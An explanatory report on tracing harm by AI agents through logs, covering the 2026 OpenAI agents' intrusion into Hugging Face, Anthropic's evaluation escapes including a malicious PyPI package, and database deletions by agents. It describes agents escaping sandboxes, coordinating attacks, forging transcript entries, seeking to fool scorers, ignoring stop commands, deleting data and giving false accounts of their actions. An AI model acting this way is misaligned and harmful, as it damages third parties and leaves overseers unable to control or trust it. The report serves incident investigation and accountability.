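# Tracing harm to AI agents through session logs, commit tags and transaction records

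## What has to be traced, and which records could show it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. Most current agents consist of a large language model and a program around it. When someone asks an agent to repair a piece of software, it opens files, runs commands, reads the error messages, edits the code and tries again, sometimes for hours and with nobody watching. Companies and individuals also use agents to query databases, answer customers and buy things. Agents sometimes cause harm, for example by deleting data or leaking a document. Tracing the harm means working back from the damage to the action that caused it, then to the agent that took the action, and then to the people answerable for the agent. How much of this can be traced depends on the records that the agent and the systems around it left.

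The basic entry in those records is the tool call, a single request by an agent to run a command, call a service, or read or change data. The model only produces text; the program around it extracts the request and carries it out. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, give an example of a tool call with an identifier, the tool's name ("get_weather") and its arguments (the location, Paris). The example is part of the chat history, which the convention makes optional to record, so a log can follow the standard without including that history.

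A session log, or transcript, is fuller. It records one agent run in order, including the instructions, visible reasoning, tool calls and their results. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, saves this log as a plain-text file on the user's machine, and the file contains everything that passes through a tool, including any password a command prints. "Audit trail" is the wider term for any set of records that someone keeps so that others can later reconstruct who did what and when.

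An agent has a developer, who made the model, and an operator, usually someone else, who started the agent and gave it access. An investigator therefore has to find out what was done, which agent or person did it, for which operator, and why. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has nearly the same list under the heading "traceable identity": which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. It leaves out the "why", which no system of identifiers could supply.

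### A deleted customer table

In an invented case, an engineer at an online shop has a coding agent on her work laptop. One afternoon she asks it to clear old test data out of the company's database. The agent writes a short cleanup script, saves it to the shop's code repository, finds her database password in a settings file, logs in as her and runs the script. The script deletes the `customers` table, which held real customers' details. The shop notices the next morning. Five records bear on what happened, and no single party holds them all.

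| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database log | The shop, or the cloud company that hosts its database | At 15:42 the engineer's account deleted `customers` | Whether she or an agent issued the command; the reason |
| Identity system's log | The shop's IT department, usually through a vendor | Her account signed in from her laptop | Any sign of the agent; what happened after the sign-in |
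| Session log | The engineer, on her laptop | Her request, the agent's visible reasoning, the script, the database's reply | Anything she typed in another window; effects that the reply did not report |
| Code history | The shop, or a code-hosting service | The script, in a commit (a saved change) under her name, perhaps with a tag naming the agent as co-author | Whether anyone ran the script, and against which database |
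| Model provider's log | The developer of the model, or a cloud company that serves it | The prompts, and the output in which the model asked to run the script | Whether the program on the laptop obeyed |

The investigator will probably start with the database log, which in this case answers the first question, though a less detailed log might not. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. In the paper's terms, the record covers the action, but nobody can recover the action from it. With a log like that, the shop would know that the engineer's account did something at 15:42 but would have to guess that it was the deletion.

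The shop can know that her account deleted the table without knowing whether she or the agent did it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital sign-in, reports that services often log an agent's calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own. Even an agent with its own account can be hard to identify. The audit logs of Entra, Microsoft's identity system, by default show operations by an agent's user account as a user's. To find out that an agent was involved, an administrator has to look up the account's identifier or match the entry against the sign-in logs, which have a filter for agents. That filter would not help the shop, because the agent signed in with a human's password and so has no agent identity to filter for.

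South proposes replacing impersonation with delegation, in which the agent presents a credential naming both itself and the person who authorised it, and the service logs both names. The technical means exist, such as an "actor" field in a common type of access token, but practice is less settled. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, were still asking the public in February 2026 how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation.

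Failing that, the shop needs the session log. If the transcript shows the agent running the script at 15:42 and the database log shows the deletion in the same minute, that is good evidence that the agent did it. But the transcript is a plain text file on the laptop of the person with the most at stake, so she can edit it or delete it with a single command. She may also have switched transcripts off months ago for unrelated reasons. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after 30 days by default.

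The question "which agent?" can also have more than one correct answer. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, consults models from other companies, and ends up breaking into a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist. An investigator might want to identify the model's version, the installed product or the particular run, and a log that identifies the version may not identify the run. *SARC*, a 2026 framework for governing agents, would require every log entry to show who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it and under whose authority. A log that names only the executing agent doesn't connect the action to whoever requested, planned or authorised it. In an example from Nian and colleagues,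 one agent hands a task to a second, which calls an outside service through a third party's add-on, and the log contains the second agent's call but nothing about the first.

### From the agent to the operator

Once the shop has established that the agent on the laptop deleted the table, it still has to ask who the agent was working for. If the shop supplied the agent and assigned the cleanup, the shop is the operator. If the engineer was using a personal subscription against company policy, the answer is less clear, and the provider may keep its records for a different length of time. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the company keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days as standard, and some enterprises can arrange for it to keep none. It keeps consumers' data for five years if they allow its use for training. So the provider's copy might outlast every other record when the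 shop is not the provider's customer.

Shared agents make this harder. Suppose the shop runs one agent for everybody. Engineering has asked it to clear test data, and marketing has asked it to remove people who unsubscribed. Both jobs are under way at 15:42, and the deletion fits either. Mishra and Sharad (2026) state the problem formally in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. Let *E* be the set of logged events and *D* the set of delegations, where a delegation is the standing authority that a person or service gives an agent for some job. The investigator wants a relation *R* ⊆ *D* × *E* that assigns each event to the delegation under which it ran. The investigator has *E*, the causal links between events, and each event's attributes (actor, action, resource and outcome). If none of the attributes encodes the delegation, and there are at least two delegations,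 then at least two different relations *R* and *R′* fit the same log, and no analysis of that log can show which is correct.

The proof is close to a restatement of its premise, but it does rule out a tempting response, which is to collect more logs of the same sort. Mishra and Sharad illustrate the point with five events from one user and one agent: the agent reads a document, searches a chat channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. Grouped by time, the events look like one job. Grouped by tool they look like two, and grouped by the identifiers that monitoring software attaches to chains of linked requests, they look like five. (A six-event example earlier in the same paper does not work, because the two groupings it offers as rivals turn out to be the same grouping. The general result does not depend on it.)

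Adding a session number to every event only partly helps, because a single job spreads over several sessions whenever the agent retries or starts helpers. Mishra and Sharad propose instead routing tool calls through a gateway that labels each call with its delegation as it happens. The gateway would not record calls that bypass it.

Mishra and Sharad point out that even a complete set of stamps would leave the fourth question unanswered. If someone uses a malicious document to trick an agent into an action, which is called prompt injection, their scheme still records that action under the user's delegation. The shop's database log would have the same line at 15:42 whether the engineer worded her request badly, the agent mistook the live database for the test copy, or somebody planted an instruction in a file that the agent read.

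### Sorting the causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for explaining why an incident happened. It draws on accident investigation, particularly an aviation scheme that traces an accident from the unsafe act back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. Its version for agents has three classes of causal factor.

*System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same wherever it runs: its training data and the feedback it received, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the program around the model). *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent could reach, and what information it encountered, including planted instructions. *Cognitive errors* are failures to observe, understand, decide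 or act correctly. System and contextual factors give rise to these errors, which are the closest of the three to the harm. Ezell and colleagues use the term for flaws that an observer can see in an agent's output and behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

In the shop's case, the agent may have overlooked that the address in the settings file was that of the live database, which would be a failure of observation. Or it may have taken "test data" to include the whole table, which would be a failure of understanding. The contextual factors would include the vague request and an accessible password that carried permission to delete. A system factor might be scaffolding that should have asked for confirmation before a destructive command but did not. More than one of these explanations can be true, and the paper acknowledges that the line between system and context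 sometimes blurs. It puts more weight on who can fix each problem. The developer can repair the scaffolding, but only the shop can remove the password from the settings file.

To test such hypotheses, investigators need three kinds of information:

- *Activity logs*: the inputs and outputs of every component of the agent, so of the filters and the scaffolding as well as the model.
- *System documentation and access*: the exact version, the record of recent changes, settings such as the random seed and, in severe cases, access to the model itself so that investigators can run the incident again.
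- *Information about tools*: what each tool allowed, how the agent got access to it, what state it was in before and after, and which errors it returned.

Ezell and colleagues also map the items on this list to the classes of cause. User prompts and tool information are relevant only to contextual factors, and change logs only to system factors. The model's reasoning traces and actions are relevant to all three, which makes the transcript the most valuable single record for this purpose. They caution that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its action.

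None of the shop's five records contains the second kind of information on the list. If an update to the model last week made it more likely to delete things, only the developer's change log would show it. Users have some of the third kind, since they know which accounts and permissions they handed over. Ezell and colleagues note that when an agent works through a web browser, the log may not even show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

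Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data without the user doing anything. From public information, Ezell and colleagues can name a likely factor in each class, but they cannot tell whether Copilot failed to recognise the hidden commands as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the activity logs, the reasoning traces and the documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix. The framework helps investigators form hypotheses, but Ezell and colleagues have not tested whether investigators who use it arrive at the right ones.

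It also offers less on whose identity an agent was using. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what security incident reports should contain. The items it adds here are the identity behind each tool call, whether the agent was acting as a particular user or under its own identity, who first set the action in motion, and which of the available tools the agent used. Recording the first two would have spared the shop most of its trouble with the second question.

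### Tracing and liability

Even if the shop gets all the records and can show that its own agent, acting on the engineer's vague instruction, mistook one database for another, no particular person necessarily has to pay. Arbel and colleagues call tying an AI's actions to a human "thin" identification. They treat it as a necessary first step in cases where a human should be liable, but the law may or may not hold that human liable. Whether the engineer was careless, whether her employer answers for her, and whether the agent's vendor sold a defective product all depend on contracts and the standard of care a court applies, which the logs don't contain.

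The records still matter to the argument. A transcript in which the agent asked "delete all 48,000 rows?" and the engineer approved would weigh heavily against her. Pustozerova and colleagues expect incident reports to inform assessments of liability, and note that courts have their own evidentiary requirements, which a log good enough for an engineer may not meet. The liability rule can also determine what the records need to show. Under a rule that made a company liable for whatever its staff and software do, the shop's customers could win without anyone finding out whether the engineer or the agent deleted the table.

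## Investigations that had full transcripts: the OpenAI and Anthropic cases of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had an easier tracing problem than the online shop, which would have had to collect evidence from an employee, a vendor and a model provider. Each company had been testing how well its models could hack, and in each case agents that should have stayed inside a test environment got into other organisations' systems. Each company had made the models, started the agents and kept the transcripts. Few investigators will ever have more evidence. Even so, OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after their intrusion ended, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest of its incidents.

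In the OpenAI case, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Investigators answered the questions about the break-in one at a time, using different records.

| Question | Record that settled it | Who held it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker do? | The agents' logs on an outside server, matched with Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face | Largely by July 16 |
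| Who was the operator? | Credentials, a server name and a storage account that turned up in both companies' investigations | Each company held part | July 20 |
| Which models? | Records of the test runs | OpenAI | July 21, with more detail in August |
| Which agents? | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages to each other | OpenAI | August |
| Why? | The reasoning in the transcripts | OpenAI | August, in part |

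### What the victim could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into some of the company's internal servers over a weekend. It said staff had used a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to work out the order of events, identify which passwords and access tokens the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

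They did not know who was behind the attack. The attacker's software looked to them like a security research program that used an unidentified language model. They wrongly suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose restrictions somebody had bypassed or an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run without restrictions.

Much of the log came from outside Hugging Face's own systems. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes at length from a later timeline in which Hugging Face explained where it got the data. The agents had been working from a server rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while shutting the intrusion down. They deciphered most of the encrypted material, matched the entries with their own platform's records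 and identified about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The staff would have had much less evidence if the agents had deleted their logs from the rented server.

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

The agents were running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability, and it intended to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents got internet access on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data.

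Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network. Agents in later test runs were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, activity that OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff following up the alert found an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", where agents had been keeping files. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

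The credentials alone would have been weak evidence. Some of those the agents used had been publicly exposed on the web, and OpenAI writes only that the match made a common origin possible. The server name and the storage account are much stronger evidence. The operator's identity is also the best corroborated finding in the case, because two separate companies held matching records. But OpenAI made the connection while following up an alert about a different attack. If its agents had stopped on July 13, making the connection might have taken much longer.

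OpenAI also found earlier contact with Hugging Face when it investigated. On May 13, an agent in a training run searched Hugging Face for a file it needed, using a user's access token that was already public. On May 26, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the May 26 activity to the July break-in. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts only on July 9. Since the tokens belonged to real users, Hugging Face's records for May would presumably show the agents' activity as those users' own.

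The review also found that agents had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, as eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported at the end of July. OpenAI judged these intrusions less serious than the one at Hugging Face.

### Two models and 1,200 agents

OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company named GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model". The August report describes the unnamed model as a research prototype, comparable in scale to Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release. Outsiders cannot check either description.

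Hugging Face could hardly have used its own logs to tell the two models apart, because the agents shared their methods. One Sol agent, for example, repeated an attack that another agent had already carried out on a different Hugging Face machine. OpenAI knew which model each test run used, and it attributes the main line of the attack to the research prototype. It says the Sol agents did less: one created a repository, one ran code on a single machine and failed to get much further, and two read small amounts of protected data.

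In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined individual agents. Two of the three work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and investigators had to find the relevant ones. These had been communicating through an improvised message board on a shared internal server, so OpenAI searched its transcripts for the board's location. The search found 1,074 transcripts from the research prototype and 122 from Sol. An earlier search for signs of the intrusion, including mentions of Hugging Face's web address, had found an overlapping set of about 285. That kind of search would presumably have exposed the attack on July 16 if anyone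 at OpenAI had had a reason to run it.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype and about 5% on Sol, though they cannot rule out that a few ran on other models.

The agent behind a tool call is the one whose transcript contains it, but messages were harder to trace. The copy of the board that OpenAI supplied had 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them fragments of files. The investigators reassembled these into more than 70,000 messages and files, and traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them. To find out how much they were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their dataset accounted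 for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because most of the transcripts had small gaps, however, they think they have a little over 90% of what the agents did there.

The agents signed their messages with names that could mislead. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a large project. On their third visit they learned that it referred to two agents. The first had started the board, and the second, working later on the same task, had adopted a variant of the name and become a coordinator.

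Even so, Wijk and colleagues could trace some of the decisive steps in the attack to particular agents, which they could not have done without the transcripts. An agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and posted them to the board. Another, JAN183411, ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of July 11 and soon became one of the attack's coordinators.

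The transcripts were less exact about timing, giving an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct when each action happened with the time and computing power available. The investigators made their own estimates and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. With transcripts like these, the shop's investigator would have had to estimate one of the two times matched at 15:42.

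Agents had also altered some of the records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries for tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, and as far as they could tell, all of them were small and obvious tests.

### On whose instructions, and why

OpenAI's instructions do not explain the attack. OpenAI told each agent to use one specified flaw in its target and warned that it would fail if it used any other. But agents also received requests and assignments from each other on the board. The coordinator that called itself PHASEONE sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that could be traced back to it. Someone reading only one of those nine transcripts would see the agent following an instruction that no human had given, and would need the board or the coordinator's transcript to find its source.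 A log that named the requester, as SARC proposes, would have helped.

Hugging Face and the outside investigators also disagreed about the agents' motive. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face concludes that the agents wanted to cheat by stealing the solutions to their test. The only customer content they had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, which fits that conclusion. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think that most of the agents were more interested in how the scoring program worked. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and many of the agents had written that their own task was impossible. A way to fool the scorer would have helped those agents more than a stolen solution, which would have been no use to them.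 The five datasets are compatible with both explanations, and the 700 agents may have had different reasons.

No human could have read all of this material in six days, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost they put at roughly $400,000, covered by free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One of them overlooked a large part of the data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, a summary did not make clear that an agent in the incident had acted maliciously and deceptively when it used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description. The investigators noticed no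 case of Sol lying to them, but are not confident they would have caught one.

Hugging Face had also used AI to read its logs, but commercial models refused the material because it was full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers. Wijk and colleagues also had trouble with safety filters until OpenAI switched the filters off. A victim with no connection to the developer could not count on such help.

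### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's search through 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Staff began the search on July 23, stopped all hacking tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents involving six runs. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment. In each incident, a model assigned to attack a fictional target broke into a real organisation's systems.

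Anthropic notified the victims on July 27. It could reach two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. Tracing usually starts with someone who knows about some damage and wants to know where it came from, but Anthropic started with the transcripts and worked from them to the victims.

One of the incidents left a public trace. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials it collected. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. But the model had registered its PyPI account with an address from a free email provider, and Anthropic does not mention anyone connecting the package with an AI test before Anthropic notified PyPI.

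In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that the AI agents it used for the July search had missed a set of relevant transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August only because they were assembling files for an outside organisation, METR, to review. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. The July post had dated the earliest incidents to April.

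Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from its hacking tests, other evaluations, training environments and elsewhere. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The search found all four known cases, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test for a search of this size. Using a model to read the transcripts also calls for some caution. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. The large search did catch the incident, so the problem does not affect all models used this way equally.

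The account of the damage also became more detailed as staff reread the transcripts. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials from one company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic also revised its explanation of why the models had acted as they did.

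### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic searched mainly for models that had gotten onto the internet when they should not have. Its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes another automated review, which covered recent evaluations of unreleased models. The models had exploited several faults in their test environments, but none of these had led to a break-in outside. Searches like these could miss a model that was supposed to be on the web and did something there that looked harmless.

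Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site that collects tips about open homicide cases for the Philadelphia police. On July 18, the model filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders.

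The police first heard of this on October 7, more than eleven weeks later, when Anthropic told them. They then found the submission in the site's tip records and confirmed that it carried a spam label and that nobody had forwarded it to them. The label had stopped the tip from doing harm, but it also gave the police little reason to look at the tip again.

The police could find the tip in their own records and read it. They learned from Anthropic that a language model had written it and that the model was working for an AI company, not a hoaxer. Anthropic also had the instructions that explained how a murder inquiry came to be involved. In the shop's case, the database log at least named a real employee whom someone could ask.

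Anthropic included the tip in a report on October 9, along with another case in which its model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic has not named the website, but Fortune reports that the company notified every agency involved. Readers can compare the Philadelphia story with the police statement, but Anthropic's account is the only source for the website case.

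### How much outsiders have seen

Most of what is known about individual agents in these cases comes from records that OpenAI and Anthropic hold. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, agreed seven questions with them, and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. It limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version written for OpenAI contained more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research prototype themselves. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their task, so the account of the activity in May comes only from OpenAI.

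They state that, except where noted, OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, and the company has published the transcript of one, the PyPI run. In July it said it could not yet release others because it had to protect the victims. It has since signed an agreement that gives METR access to the transcripts and lets its staff share confidential information.

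An operator that is not also the developer would probably have found much less. If a customer had run the January test under Anthropic's standard 30-day limit, Anthropic would have deleted its copy by early March. It would have deleted its copy of the Philadelphia run in mid-August, seven weeks before the police heard about the tip. Any investigation would then have depended on whether the customer had saved the transcripts and chose to search them for victims who had not complained.

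Even the fullest of these investigations traces the harm only as far as the company. Schneier compares the break-in with the Morris worm, a program that a student released onto the internet in 1988 and that spread out of control. He asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The answer probably depends partly on what people at OpenAI knew and when.

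On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5 responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline and put fixes in place, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet and began looking for material on Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. A court or regulator judging the staff's decisions would need their messages and incident tickets, because the agents' transcripts record only what the agents did.

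## Incidents with partial records, disputed causes or no known operator

OpenAI and Anthropic could search their own transcripts. Outsiders looking into an incident usually have only some screenshots, a company's statement, or the agent's explanation when asked what had gone wrong. Five incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 left evidence of this sort. The table gives the best public evidence for the answer to each tracing question.

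| Incident | What happened | Which agent or person | For which operator | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 | The user and Replit agree | The user and Replit agree | The user | The agent's explanation |
| AWS outage, December 2025 | Amazon confirms an outage but plays down its scale | Unnamed employees name the Kiro agent | Amazon | Amazon and the employees disagree |
| Matplotlib attack, February 2026 | Public posts | Activity data point to an agent, perhaps with a human directing it | An anonymous person with access to the agent's blog | That person's account, which nobody can verify |
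| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | The user's account | The user's account | The user | The user's reconstruction |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | The founder's account | The founder's account | PocketOS | The agent's explanation |

### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people make software by describing it. The agent then deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

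Nobody disputes what happened or which agent did it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company's agent had deleted data from the production database and, SFist (2025) reports, called this "unacceptable". A company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so his statement is stronger evidence than Lemkin's posts alone. Replit was also well placed to know, because Lemkin had built everything on its platform, including the database, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post. The company therefore presumably held both the database log and the session log, which in the online shop's case were held by different parties. Lemkin was the operator, though Replit's platform had let an agent doing development work reach live data. Masad announced that Replit would automatically keep development work separate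 from live data.

The reason for the deletion is much less clear. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking in response to empty queries". The session log could confirm that some queries came back empty and that the deletion followed, but not that the agent panicked. A human engineer might explain such a mistake that way, and a model trained on human writing can produce the same explanation whether or not anything like panic played a part.

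The agent also wrote that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin was able to test this claim, and soon afterwards he reported, in posts that LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback had worked. SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal the deletion, while Fortune allows that it may not have been aware of the recovery options. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent instead of relying on it.

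The agent also produced false data. The Register used the phrase "faked data" in the headline of *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). AI Investigations, a website that compiles case files on AI incidents from public sources, writes that the agent fabricated records and so contaminated its own evidence trail. An investigator would have to work out which entries were real, and would want a log that the agent could not write to.

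Restoring the data may have further altered the evidence. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation as warning that a rollback also affects "AI conversation context". Replit may well have kept a copy of the conversation elsewhere, but a user in Lemkin's position would do better to save it before rolling back.

NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". AI Investigations, which last reviewed its files in June 2026, lists the case as having no published investigation. The agent's own answers are still the main public evidence for why it deleted the database.

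### A written confession

An agent's account of itself was again central to the story of an incident in April 2026. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said at one point that three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days later.

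Crane asked the agent to explain and published its reply, which he called a "written confession". The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything. It said it had acted on its own "to 'fix' the credential mismatch".

Anyone with the session log could easily check parts of the confession, such as whether someone had requested a deletion, whether a login problem had come up, which command the agent ran, and whether its instructions included a rule against destructive actions. The agent's claim about its purpose is harder to check. The agent wrote it after the damage, in answer to a question about what had happened, and could have reread the conversation and guessed, much as an outsider would. The guess may be right, but the confession, which was all newspaper readers had, adds little to the log it was probably based on.

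AI Investigations advises treating an agent's statements about itself as "artifacts, not testimony", and tells incident responders not to ask the agent for its reasons in the first hours. It recommends experiments instead, in which investigators recreate the situation, run the agent many times, change one condition and see how often the behaviour recurs. Crane could have tried this with and without the login problem. If the agent deleted the database about as often either way, the confession would look doubtful.

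Mallett's article also shows how easily an agent can be attributed to the wrong company. It describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but Anthropic made the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anysphere makes Cursor, and PocketOS was the operator. A customer with a lost booking who relied on the article would have complained to the wrong firm.

A similar accident produced a more useful explanation. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a website's live systems, including a database with years of course data, while using Claude Code. This happened because a small setup mistake on a new laptop left the agent unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Another engineer could check that explanation by repeating the mistake on a test system, without asking the agent anything. Grigorev got the data back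 with help from Amazon's support staff. He also blamed himself for letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes.

### The deleted inbox

In the OpenClaw case, the user supplied the explanation. OpenClaw is an agent program that people run on their own computers or rented servers, using a language model of their choice. According to AI Investigations, on February 22, 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails in bulk from the inbox of a director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. The director had told the agent not to act on the emails, and it ignored commands to stop.

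The usual explanation is context compaction. A language model can take in a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the program running the model replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary left out the instruction not to act, the model would have continued without it. AI Investigations points out that this is the director's own reconstruction and that nobody else has examined it.

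This reconstruction is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the commands to stop also failed, because compaction affects old text and those commands were new. Their failure needs a further explanation, for example that the program did not pass new messages to the model during the deletions.

An ordinary transcript might mislead a reader. It could show the instruction near the top and the deletions further down, and the reader would conclude that the model had seen the instruction and disobeyed it. To check this, an investigator would need the exact text that the program sent to the model just before the first deletion. This is a practical reason for Ezell and colleagues' demand for the inputs and outputs of every component, not just those of the agent as a whole.

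### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a popular free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain it, and one of them, Scott Shambaugh, reviews code that strangers propose. In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a change on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote at the time that the proposal answered a request for a minor speed improvement, labelled "Good first issue", and was clearly the work of an AI. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

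Shambaugh gives his reasons for the rejection in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his own site. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it from a human either.

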